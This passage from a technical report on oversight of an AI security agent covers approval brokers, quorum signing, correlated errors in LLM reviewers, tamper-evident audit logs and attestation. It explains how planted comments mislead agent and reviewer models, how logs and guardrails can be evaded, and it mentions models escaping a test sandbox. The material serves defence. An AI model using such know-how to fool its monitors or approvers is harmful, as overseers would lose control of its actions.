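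The rule works less well for the service account, because the agent may not have the account's tokens. The service would then have to accept an account name, and an attacker who controlled the agent's host could submit the names of all the defenders. Some existing tools make a mass lockout easy. GitHub's *Credential authorizations* describes a single request that revokes every user's credential authorisations across an enterprise.

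Mass lockouts can happen without an attacker too. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that in April 2025, Microsoft found it had been logging some users' refresh tokens instead of only their metadata. When it cancelled the tokens, it generated false alerts that users' credentials had leaked. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes lockouts across various organisations. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an affected administrator uses the audit log to trace his lockout to a Microsoft component he had never encountered. Cancelling the tokens was reasonable, but it locked out people who would have had to deal with a real attack.

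GitHub has since narrowed its emergency controls. *Enterprise-wide credential management tools for incident response* (2026) describes tools that can block single sign-on for everyone except the enterprise's owners, so an owner can still undo the block. *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes a control that lets administrators revoke one type of credential instead of all of a user's credentials at once, as the earlier control did.

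A revoke-only service for the security agent could combine several of these limits. It should disable accounts rather than delete them, notify the owners, and reject requests to disable emergency administrator accounts. It could also stop after, say, three accounts in an hour and alert a person. An attacker would need 100 hours to disable 300 accounts at that rate, but disabling three well-chosen accounts could still stop a payment system, so important service accounts may also need a person's approval. Each request should work only once, or an attacker could resend an old one after an administrator had restored the account.

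| When the revocation service is unreachable | Can a cancelled approval still work? | Can the agent revoke the account? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | No | No | An intruder keeps access by blocking a connection |
| Allow every request | Yes | Yes | An attacker uses cancelled certificates |
| Wait for a human override | Only if the operator approves it | Only after the operator acts | Nobody answers in time |
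| Refuse everything except revocation | Only if it is for a revocation | Yes, within the limits | Defenders lose their accounts |

For an urgent revocation, refusing everything else is probably best. But the revoke-only service must use a separate network connection, or the attacker can block both services together. It also holds its own standing credential. This is easier to accept than giving the agent one, because the service is small and can't grant access, but the service still needs the same protection as the broker.

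### Closing every other route

The broker protects the database password only if the database and the password store reject changes from any other source. The security proof by He and Yu explicitly requires this, and also requires that no agent hold a credential for changing production systems. If the agent keeps an old administrator password in a settings file, an attacker can use it to bypass the broker.

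On AWS, the design denies high-risk changes across the organisation unless the request comes from the broker or from a session the broker created and labelled. The agent's role can only read data and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, ordinary agent accounts cannot change protected resources, and an extra check rejects any change that does not match a certificate in the broker's records.

These cloud rules do not cover every way to change a database password. A database administrator may log in and change it directly. AWS's rotation function can also change it, so the company must make sure that only the broker can start the function or edit its code. Account revocation has similar alternative routes, including the Defender sensor, which can disable accounts from a domain controller. The company has to list all of these routes and close or restrict each one, which He and Yu admit is complicated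 in older systems. It should then test each route by trying to make a change without a certificate.

The broker is also an obvious target, because it can obtain the powers that the company took away from all its agents. He and Yu suggest running it in a secure enclave or on a restricted private network. Only the enclave protects the broker from its host's administrator, though the enclave is still vulnerable to the hardware attacks already described.

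The broker's database and clock also need protection. The prototype stores used nonces in an ordinary cloud database, so anyone who restores an earlier copy can make a used certificate acceptable again until its window closes or the epoch changes. A slow clock could extend that window. The request format from He and Yu includes the time of execution, but the broker should rely on its own clock, because an attacker on the agent's host could write any time into the request.

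Even a well-protected broker does not check whether an approved action is wise. If someone steals the admission service's signing key, or alters the alert before it reaches the service, the broker may receive a valid certificate for disabling the incident team lead's account. All eight checks would pass, and the broker would disable the account.

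## Dividing an action among several parties

One stolen signing key can be enough to make the execution broker disable the wrong account. Separation of duties divides an action among several parties so that none can complete or hide it alone. An attacker then has to compromise several of them, or something they all rely on.

### From bank boxes to NIST's controls

A bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes this requirement among its eight design principles for protecting computers and calls it "separation of privilege". Different people, programs or organisations can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust should be enough to open the lock. The protection against deception is less certain, because one false message can deceive both keyholders.

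David Clark and David Wilson brought a similar rule from accounting into computer security in 1987. In their example, a company orders goods, records the delivery, records the invoice and authorises the payment. An employee who controlled all four steps could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived, so the company gives the steps to different people. Their model also stops whoever certifies a program from running it. For a security agent, this means the person who approves the tool client's code shouldn't also operate it.

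People can change roles from one task to the next. An engineer may propose one password rotation and approve another, as long as nobody does both for the same rotation. To enforce this, the approval service has to identify who is behind each request. If the agent runs on an engineer's own account and that engineer approves its proposal, only one party has taken part.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) turns the principle into specific controls. Control AC-5, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, covers separation of duties in general. Under it, the people who administer access control must not also administer audit. According to the control, violations can span several systems, so checking each system separately may miss them.

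Control AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands the organisation selects. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* suggests rotating this duty so that any two approvers have less opportunity to collude. NIST has similar controls for changing systems and for deleting backups. Another of its controls, which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* gives in an earlier version, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit information, so no single administrator could delete the orders database's audit log.

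### Roles for the leaked password

For the leaked database password and the reporting program's service account, a company could assign five roles:

- The security agent is the proposer. It can read evidence and submit requests.
- An engineer on call is the approver.
- The broker is the executor.
- A policy administrator decides which actions need approval, and from how many people.
- An auditor reads the records and can't change any of the systems.

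Two of these parties working together can still do harm. The table assumes that the other three are honest.

| Colluding pair | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Agent and approver | Disable the incident team lead's account with a valid approval |
| Agent and broker | Set a password they know, behind a request that looks routine |
| Agent and policy administrator | Remove the need for approval, then request anything |
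| Agent and auditor | Close the alert without revoking anything, and leave the omission out of the review |
| Approver and broker | Approve one change and carry out another |
| Approver and policy administrator | Make one approval enough for every action |
| Approver and auditor | Accept a request they know is wrong and ignore it in the review |
| Broker and policy administrator | Make any change, under a rule that permits it |
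| Broker and auditor | Make any change and hide it |
| Policy administrator and auditor | Weaken a rule without anyone noticing, for somebody else to use |

The broker and the auditor are the worst pair to have compromised, because together they can complete an action and hide it. A compromised broker on its own could disable any account it has permission to disable, though an honest auditor would find the unapproved change. The company can reduce this risk by having the identity service check the approvals itself before it disables an account. The broker could then still withhold or delay an approved revocation, but it couldn't disable an account without approval.

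An attacker who controls shared infrastructure can get around a division of roles without persuading anyone to collude. If the agent, the broker and the approval website all run in one cloud account, its administrator controls the proposer, the executor and what the approver sees, even if the organisation chart lists three separate roles. Microsoft warns that roles which each look reasonable can combine to allow a damaging chain of actions, and recommends tools that analyse permissions together. That analysis should also cover the administrators of the machines on which the agent, broker and approval website run.

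### EHV's division of policy, enforcement and audit

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design that keeps two of these roles out of reach of the machine running the agent. People write policies outside the TEE and sign them with keys in an external HSM or key service. Code inside the TEE checks the signatures and enforces the policies, but has no key to sign new ones. Separate systems outside the TEE check the signed records this code produces.

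EHV enforces a policy while the model is still writing its tool call. A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token and choosing among the likelier ones. EHV turns the policy into a table of which tokens may follow the text so far. It leaves the scores of permitted tokens unchanged and sets all other scores to minus infinity, so the model can never choose those tokens. Under a policy that names only the reporting program's account, the model could not complete a "disable account" call with any other name. But EHV checks only the form of the call. Sharma acknowledges that a well-formed but harmful action would run and receive a clean compliance record.

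Keeping the policy keys outside the TEE prevents someone who breaks into one TEE from signing a false policy that other machines would accept. Sharma also claims that a breach of the enforcement code would stop all actions and leave the audit intact. This is hard to accept, because the same paper concedes that an attacker running code inside the TEE, perhaps through StackWarp, would compromise both the merging of policies and the filtering of tokens. That attacker could ignore the genuine policy instead of forging one. The breached code also writes the records, so the auditor could receive validly signed records of events that never happened.

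The paper is also inconsistent about where the filtering happens. One passage puts it inside the TEE and another puts it on the GPU, which the design treats as untrusted. If the filter runs on the GPU, whoever controls the GPU could remove it.

Sharma tested a small formal model of the design by computer. The test covered 324 distinct states, with only one agent and three possible actions, and found no violation. Sharma reports no speed measurements, so the figure of under a millisecond per check is a target. EHV is more useful as a plan for dividing the roles than as evidence that the division withstands an attack.

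### Quorum arithmetic

An attacker might control the engineer on call, or the engineer might be asleep. Quorum approval, a rule that at least $m$ of $n$ named parties must approve, can reduce both risks. If an attacker controls each party independently with probability $p$, the chance of controlling enough of them to approve an action is

$$P = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers will answer if $p$ is instead the probability that each one is available. The table uses a 5% chance that each party is compromised and a 90% chance that each is available. Its last column gives the chance that the attacker controls at least $n - m + 1$ parties, which is enough to block an action by refusing.

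| Rule | Attacker can approve | Enough approvers are available | Attacker can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of five approvers is better than relying on a single approver in every column. Requiring all three of three makes a false approval about one-ninth as likely as requiring three of five, but more than a quarter of the time the company would be unable to act. It also lets any one compromised approver block the revocation, which is all an intruder needs to keep using the service account.

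These figures depend heavily on the parties being independent. Five engineers who approve through the same identity service are not independent, because the administrator of that service could log in as each of them.

### Signing without a whole key

The simplest way to enforce a quorum is to give each approver a signing key and have the broker count valid signatures. But some systems accept only one signature, and the broker described earlier trusts one admission service's key. Threshold signing divides that key into shares. Any $m$ holders can together produce one ordinary signature, but none of them ever has the whole key.

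A toy version with a 2-of-3 rule shows how this works. Suppose the secret key is 7, and the shares are points on a line that starts at 7:

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x, \qquad f(1) = 10, \quad f(2) = 13, \quad f(3) = 16$$

One share reveals nothing about where the line starts, but two determine it. Now suppose that signing means multiplying the key by a number $h$ calculated from the message. The first two holders compute $10h$ and $13h$ separately, and anyone can combine the results:

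$$2 \times 10h - 13h = 7h$$

The result is the signature that the whole key would have produced, although nobody calculated the key, 7. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide the signature by $h$ to recover the key, so real schemes use mathematical groups in which that division is infeasible. A 3-of-5 rule also replaces the line with a curve that three points determine.

Threshold signing would remove the single key that an attacker could steal to forge a certificate, but it wouldn't help with the database password. The holders should generate their shares of the key jointly, because if one machine generates the key and then splits it, that machine's administrator could copy the key first. The auditor also needs a separate record of who approved, because the finished signature doesn't show which holders took part.

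### A second model is a weak second approver

A company might want to use language models as approvers because they are available at any hour. Using a second copy of the agent's own model adds very little protection. Both copies have the same weights, so a planted comment that works on one will probably work on the other. An attacker can also refine the comment against one copy before using it on both.

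Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a bad request with probability $p$, and the correlation between their failures is $r$. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability,

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both fail}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Rearranging this gives the chance that both approve the bad request:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + rp(1-p)$$

At $p = 5\%$, independent reviewers both fail 0.25% of the time. With $r = 0.5$, the figure is

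$$0.0025 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.026$$

or 2.6%. The second reviewer therefore cuts the failure rate roughly in half, rather than by a factor of 20. At $r = 1$, it does nothing.

Choosing a model from another company should make errors less correlated, but possibly not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

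They also had models grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A model reviewing a security agent's proposals would probably also approve mistakes that it would make itself.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the formula, a correlation of 0.77 would give a joint failure rate of 3.9%, while 0.2 would give 1.2%. This comparison is rough because errors in numerical forecasts are not the same as wrong approvals.

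Tieman and Markou (2026) measured shared errors more carefully and found lower numbers in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and subtracted the agreement expected because most models tend to give certain wrong answers. They also estimated how differently two models write by compressing their outputs together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. Excess agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Comparing the meaning of the outputs did not reveal this difference. A company could use the compression test to choose its second model, although even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

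The correction makes sense for comparing models, but it removes part of the risk that matters here. A planted comment is a wrong answer that an attacker has made tempting. Tieman and Markou also argue that a comparison of agents should cover their instructions, memory and tools as well as their models. Two very different models could both fail if they read the same altered note.

Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that sending a request to a person whenever the models disagree could work better than a vote. People would have more requests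 to review, however, and an attacker could cause disagreement to delay a revocation.

None of these studies measured decisions to approve a security action, so they don't establish 0.5 or 0.77 as the correct value of $r$ for an approver, but they are still good evidence against assuming that $r$ is zero. Ordinary code that checks the account name against a separately maintained list, followed by a person who can telephone the account's owner, should have less in common with the agent than a second model does.

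### How several signers approved the Bybit theft

Human approvers can fail together as well, particularly if they all look at the same screen. Suppose the 3-of-5 approvers use one website, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker controls it. If a false display deceives everyone, the chance of a false approval becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0012 = 0.011$$

or 1.1%, more than nine times the figure for the quorum alone. Adding approvers could never bring it below 1%.

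On 21 February 2025, attackers exploited this kind of shared dependency to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the money in a "cold" wallet, whose signing keys stay offline, and managed it through a service called Safe{Wallet}. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to approve a transaction. The approvers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

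The attack began 17 days earlier at Safe{Wallet}, the company behind the website. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports findings that the company published after hiring the security firm Mandiant. On 4 February, a Safe{Wallet} developer downloaded a malicious project, probably after someone tricked him, and the attackers took over his laptop. They then hijacked his AWS session tokens, which let them bypass multi-factor authentication. He was one of very few employees with that level of access.

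According to the security company Hacken, the attackers used that access two days before the theft to alter a script in the AWS storage from which Safe{Wallet} served its website. The script changed both the transaction during signing and what the signers saw. The real transaction made the wallet run code from the attackers' contract with the wallet's authority. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious script was gone from the website two minutes after the theft. Investigators from the firm Sygnia found a copy in a Chrome browser's cache.

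The two companies had an interest in blaming each other, so their agreement on the cause is more convincing. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation accepted that a compromised Safe{Wallet} developer's machine had led to a disguised transaction. Bybit said that Sygnia and another firm, Verichains, had found no sign of a compromise in Bybit's infrastructure. That may well be true, but Bybit's approval process depended on a website that another company ran, so its approvals could fail to protect it even if its own systems were intact.

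The signers had another chance to notice. Their hardware device held the signing key and had its own display, which the altered website did not control in the same way. Fierman, an expert cited in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, says they approved the transaction without checking its full details on that device.

The quorum rule and the signatures worked as designed. An attacker could use the same method against the leaked-password response by showing three engineers a request to disable "sales-reporting" while their devices signed a request to disable the incident team lead's account.

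### What an approver must see

To make sure that the approver sees the request that will run, a device outside the control of the agent's infrastructure, such as a separate phone or hardware key with a screen, should handle it in this order:

1. It receives the complete request, rather than a summary that the agent has written.
2. It works out from that request what to display.
3. After the approver agrees, it signs a hash of the same request.
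4. The broker calculates the hash of the request it is about to execute and refuses if the two differ.

If anyone changes the account name before the first step, the approver sees the changed name. If they change it afterwards, the broker's check fails. Someone could still tamper with an approver's phone, so the administrator of the agent's host shouldn't also manage the approvers' phones.

The display needs to state the exact target, the effect and the expiry. For the service account, it might read as follows.

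| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The affected account | The service account "sales-reporting" in the company directory |
| Effect | Contain the incident | Block new logins and end all sessions; tonight's sales report will not run |
| Expiry | Not shown | Approval works once and ends at 10:30 |

For the password rotation, the target should include the database user and the server address, since an attacker might change either. It shouldn't include the new password.

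A trusted screen is of little use if approvers can't understand what it shows. An approver can't tell one account from another from a 64-character hash, and will probably press "approve" anyway. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they must translate what they want into a very different language. The device should show names that people recognise and highlight small differences between them, such as between "sales-reporting" and "sales-reporting-admin".

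AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences along with the proposed action. Reviewers need this to judge whether a revocation makes sense. But whoever controls the agent's host can write a convincing explanation for a bad request, so the display should separate that explanation from the details that the approver's signature covers. The warning about the sales report could also be wrong if someone has edited the inventory of programs.

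The approval workflow that AWS describes has another weakness against infrastructure attackers. The workflow pauses and sends a token to an approval application, which shows the decision to the reviewer and then returns the answer using its own credentials. Whoever controls the application could therefore return "approved" without showing the decision to anyone. If reviewers signed their answers on their own devices, the broker wouldn't have to trust the application.

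### Tired approvers

AWS warns that sending every agent action to a person for approval leads to reviewer fatigue and "rubber-stamp approvals". This is plausible, but AWS bases it on experience rather than measurement. In the router study described earlier, most of the exposed Codex sessions executed tool calls without asking for approval. This is only weak evidence of fatigue, because the users may never have wanted to be asked.

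Requiring a quorum adds to the review workload. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and a careful review takes two minutes, one approver needs 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three people must approve each request, so the total rises to 20 hours. Almost nobody would keep reviewing carefully at that rate for long. Sorting actions into risk tiers can limit approval to the few that need it.

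Fatigue also makes approvers less independent. An engineer who sees that two respected colleagues have already approved a rotation may assume they checked the server address, while the colleagues assumed somebody else would. The approval service can reduce this by hiding each person's decision until everyone has answered. It could also assign approvers different checks, such as the target for one and the alert's origin for another.

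AWS suggests letting reviewers approve a routine pattern once, so that later matching requests go through automatically. Each grant should cover a specific command, form of parameter or resource, and the company must be able to revoke it. A grant to read the orders database's login records seems reasonable, but one to "rotate passwords" would let an attacker start any rotation without a new review. AWS says companies should never issue such unlimited grants.

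The company can measure the problem by logging when each request reached a reviewer and when the answer came back, as AWS recommends. Someone who approves a complicated rotation in three seconds probably hasn't read it. A more direct test is to insert harmless fake requests with the wrong account name and count how many reviewers notice. The results would also give a better value for $p$ than the assumed 5%.

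### When nobody answers

The quorum table uses a 90% chance that each approver is available, but that chance depends on how soon the company needs an answer. If each approver had only a 50% chance of responding within five minutes at night, a 3-of-5 rule would succeed 50% of the time instead of 99.1%. A 1-of-5 rule would succeed 96.9% of the time.

The company can therefore let one party revoke access but require several to restore it. One engineer could immediately disable the reporting program's account and lock the leaked database login, perhaps through the revoke-only service described earlier. This would keep the database safe while the approvers wake up. Three of the five would then have to approve re-enabling the account and setting the new password, because each step restores working access.

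This rule has a price. If an attacker controls each of the five engineers with probability 5%, the chance of controlling at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^5 = 0.226$$

or 22.6%. That is the chance that somebody could wrongly disable an account, compared with 0.12% for wrongly restoring one. The imbalance is acceptable for a reporting program, but not for an account that runs a hospital's medication system.

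If one engineer can revoke access but restoring it takes several approvers, an attacker could also exploit the difference. With one compromised engineer, the attacker might revoke the accounts of three other approvers, leaving too few people to restore anything. Approvers' signing keys should keep working when someone disables their ordinary accounts, and cancelling one of those keys should require a quorum. The company must also make sure that no automatic routine re-enables disabled accounts without the required approvals. Microsoft warns about employee-account routines that could do this.

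Some emergencies require granting access rather than revoking it. If an attack locks out the incident team lead at 3 a.m. and only two of five approvers answer, the company may need a separate emergency procedure. For example, it could keep an emergency credential offline in two parts, held by people outside the normal group of approvers. Each use should alert everyone, grant access only briefly and be reviewed the next day.

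An attacker who can block messages to the approvers can create an emergency by making them appear unreachable, then request the procedure with fewer checks, so silence should never count as approval for a grant. Sharma rates the remaining risk of abused human overrides as medium, even with signed approvals, restricted roles and logging. EHV accepts an emergency policy reset only from someone with policy-signing authority, and at most once every half epoch (30 seconds in the paper's medical example). Without the rate limit, an attacker could keep the agents busy with repeated resets.

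NIST's wording on emergencies has changed. An earlier version, in Tenable's *AC-3(2)*, says that organisations do not require two approvers when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. Under the current text, organisations are asked to consider the risk that dual authorisation poses in such cases. This is an improvement, because a blanket exemption would let an attacker avoid the second approval by staging a crisis, but the company still has to decide in advance which actions can go ahead with one approver.

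Those decisions need testing before a real break-in. Microsoft recommends practising the steps for disabling an agent's identity, rotating its credentials and reversing its mistakes. At least one rehearsal should take place at night with two approvers deliberately left out, and another with the usual messaging service switched off. If the remaining approvers take 40 minutes to restore a wrongly disabled account, the company learns roughly how long an outage one compromised engineer with the power to revoke access could cause.

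## Signed records and tests of the result

Approvers can restore a wrongly disabled account only after somebody notices the agent's mistake. An auditor can read the records that the broker and other systems keep, or test what changed in the orders database and the identity service. Records show who asked for a change and who approved it, but whoever writes them can leave things out. A test can show that the leaked password still works even if every record lists the rotation as successful.

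### What one record must bind together

Suppose the broker has just disabled the reporting program's service account. A useful record of that action has seven parts.

| Part | Example | What an attacker could do if the signature did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent's complete call to disable "sales-reporting" | Attribute a call to the agent that it never made |
| Approvals | The engineer's signature over a hash of that request | Attach an approval for something else |
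| Code measurement | The hash of the broker's code | Hide that a modified broker acted |
| Policy | The hash of policy version 14 | Claim that a looser rule was in force |
| Target | The account's permanent identifier in the directory | Substitute another account |
| Result | The identity service's reply | Turn a failure into a success |
| Time | 10:22:07, and the entry's number in the log | Present last month's revocation as today's |

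One signature has to cover all seven. If the broker signed the approval and the result separately, someone with access to the stored records could pair Monday's approval to disable "sales-reporting" with Tuesday's record that the incident team lead's account was disabled, and both signatures would still be valid.

The broker described earlier signs a record of each outcome, but it bases that record only on the reply it receives. If someone between the broker and the identity service forges a reply of "disabled", even an uncompromised broker will sign a false result. The identity service can prevent this by signing its reply together with a hash of the request.

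### A chain of three entries

Signing individual records does not stop an administrator from deleting them. A hash chain makes deletions and edits easier to detect, because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, specifies such a log for AI agents. It requires fields for the agent's identity, the action and the outcome, and chains the entries with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

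A toy version shows how the chain works. Suppose software turns each entry into a number $e_i$ and computes its hash from that number and the previous hash, keeping only the last two digits:

$$h_i = (7h_{i-1} + e_i) \bmod 100, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The broker has disabled the wrong account. An attacker later edits entry 2 to name "sales-reporting" instead, which changes that entry's number from 26 to 27.

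| Entry | Original content | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer approves disabling "sales-reporting" | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | Broker disables the incident team lead's account | 26 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | Agent closes the alert | 58 | 49 | 56 |

An auditor who wrote down the final hash, 49, will notice that the log now ends in 56. With this toy function, the attacker could also adjust entry 3 until the chain ended in 49 again. SHA-256 makes finding such an adjustment infeasible.

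The auditor needs to keep the 49 somewhere the attacker can't reach. Otherwise the attacker can recalculate every later hash and make the edited chain as consistent as the original. Signing each hash prevents this if the attacker lacks the signing key, but signatures are optional in Sharif's format. A company that worries about its own log administrator should require signatures. Even then, the administrator can delete entry 3 and leave a shorter chain that passes every check.

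### Missing actions and split histories

Suppose that at 10:40 an intruder uses a stolen administrator password to re-enable the service account directly in the directory. The broker never handles the change, so the chain has no entry for it. The chain still ends in 49 and every hash is correct. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission, because the change never received a number.

The auditor can find this omission by comparing the broker's log with the identity service's list of changes. If the identity service lists two changes to the account and the broker recorded only one, someone has to explain the other. The broker should also write a signed entry before it obtains a credential, so that a crash mid-action still leaves an unfinished entry.

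A log's operator can also keep two chains and show them to different readers. The auditor might see a chain in which the broker disabled the account at 10:22, while the identity team sees one in which an approver cancelled the request at 10:21. The identity team would think the account was supposed to be active. If the operator holds the signing key, both chains carry valid signatures. The auditor and the identity team would discover the difference only by comparing their latest hashes.

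### Witnesses and transparency logs

A witness is an outside party that makes this comparison routinely. It stores the log's latest hash and signs a new one only if the operator has added to the old log without changing it. Readers reject any log that too few witnesses have signed.

How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might cheat. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, $f$ of them will sign anything, and readers require $m$ signatures. The dishonest witnesses can sign both histories, but each honest one signs only one. Two histories would therefore need $2(m-f)$ honest signatures from $n-f$ honest witnesses, which is impossible if

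$$2(m-f) > n-f, \quad \text{or} \quad m > \frac{n+f}{2}$$

Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses is not enough if one witness is dishonest, because that witness could sign two conflicting versions of the log, each with a different honest witness. Requiring three of four is enough to protect against one dishonest witness, and the log can still grow if one witness is offline.

A transparency log makes such checks practical for many readers. Its operator hashes the records in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single root hash covers all the records. To prove that one record is in a log of about a million, the operator supplies only 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is about a million. A similarly short proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's. Witnesses sign the root hashes.

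SCITT is the IETF's draft architecture for such logs. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format that a SCITT log can accept. The format covers an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, so it could help an auditor find the planted comment that misled the agent.

A company would normally publish only a hash of each record. Each record should contain a random value. Without it, an intruder could guess likely records, such as "disable sales-reporting" at 10:22, and hash each guess until one matched. The timing of new entries may still reveal that a response has begun.

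If witnesses sign once an hour, the operator can rewrite anything from the past hour that nobody else has copied. Witnesses also cannot detect the unlogged change at 10:40. An urgent revocation shouldn't wait for their signatures, which an intruder could block.

### TRACE's record format

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a proposed standard format for records of what an agent did inside a TEE. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, introduced it in June 2026 with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would govern TRACE, which OPAQUE had contributed. *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own description from June, labels the format a developer preview and warns of incompatible changes before version 1.0.

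The Linux Foundation originally stated that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, would host the technical work, and Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) repeats this. The Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) corrected its article after learning of the change. The correction doesn't explain the removal, so it is unclear whether CoSAI has a formal role.

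A TRACE record combines existing standards in one signed envelope, an Entity Attestation Token (EAT). The project's sample record has these main fields.

| Field | Contents | Standard behind it |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| `iat` | The time of issue | EAT |
| `model` | The provider, version and a hash of the weights | Formats for listing software and AI components |
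| `runtime` | The TEE platform and code measurement | RATS and EAT |
| `build_provenance` | Who built the code, and a hash | SLSA |
| `policy` | A hash of the policy, its version and whether the system enforced it | None listed |
| `tool_transcript` | One hash of the tool calls, and their number | MCP and A2A |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's conclusion about the TEE | EAR |
| `transparency` | A link to the record's entry in a public registry | SCITT |
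| `cnf` | A public key | EAT |

Another field classifies the data, for example as confidential. The agent can prove that the record belongs to it by using the private key that matches the public key in `cnf`. As with key release, the processor's attestation report needs to cover that public key. A reader can check the record without contacting its issuer.

The sample record has no separate fields for approvals, target or result. The hash of the tool calls could cover all three, but only if the transcript includes them. The auditor also needs the transcript to read them. If an administrator deletes the transcript, the record still shows that the agent made three tool calls, but not whose account it disabled.

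The sample also shows why an auditor should compare fields as well as check the signature. Its `iat` value is 23 June 2025, while the registry link is dated 23 June 2026. This is presumably a slip in the example, but a valid signature wouldn't reveal such an error. The sample also includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. An agent that reaches a model over the network can't calculate that hash, so the provider would have to supply it.

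OPAQUE (2026) promotes TRACE by citing a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Its chief executive overstates what the standard can do by saying it can "prove what they actually did". TRACE covers the tool calls that the measured software handles, and a model that escapes by an unexpected route no longer acts through that software. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, says more carefully that a record can verify the conditions under which an agent ran but not that its decisions were correct or safe. An attacker who can forge attestation could also forge the record.

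### Proving that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem. The developer of an online agent claims that a guardrail, which is screening software, checks all of the agent's responses and tool calls, but users can't see whether the guardrail is running.

In their system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and starts the wrapper in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, so its instructions stay private. For each question $x$ and response $r$, the wrapper obtains a signed attestation containing its measurement and

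$$d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$$

The user computes the expected measurement from the published code, then checks the measurement, the signature and $d$. If all three are correct, the wrapper with that guardrail produced that response to that question.

Jin and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer. The checks detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, an altered attestation in all 100 attempts, and an altered response in all 100 attempts. Any correct use of hashes and signatures should detect these changes, so the tests mainly show that the implementation works.

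The researchers also compared the system with an ordinary server on two sets of questions. The enclave slowed the guardrails by 29.7% and 27.8%, and the agent's responses by 38.0% and 24.8%. The paper's introduction gives an average of 34%, which matches the first set alone; all four figures average about 30%. Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The enclave's server cost only $0.192 per hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as the ordinary server, mostly because the enclave needs more memory.

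A dishonest developer can run the guardrail and still mislead users. Because the guardrail's code is public, the developer can privately try different wordings until a harmful response gets through. This may not take long, since Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, for example by running commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text instructions that cannot run as code.

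The system also lets the developer hash only the response. A developer could then take a genuine proof for "the account is disabled" from one incident and present it in another. Including the question in the hash helps prevent this, especially if the user adds a nonce to the question.

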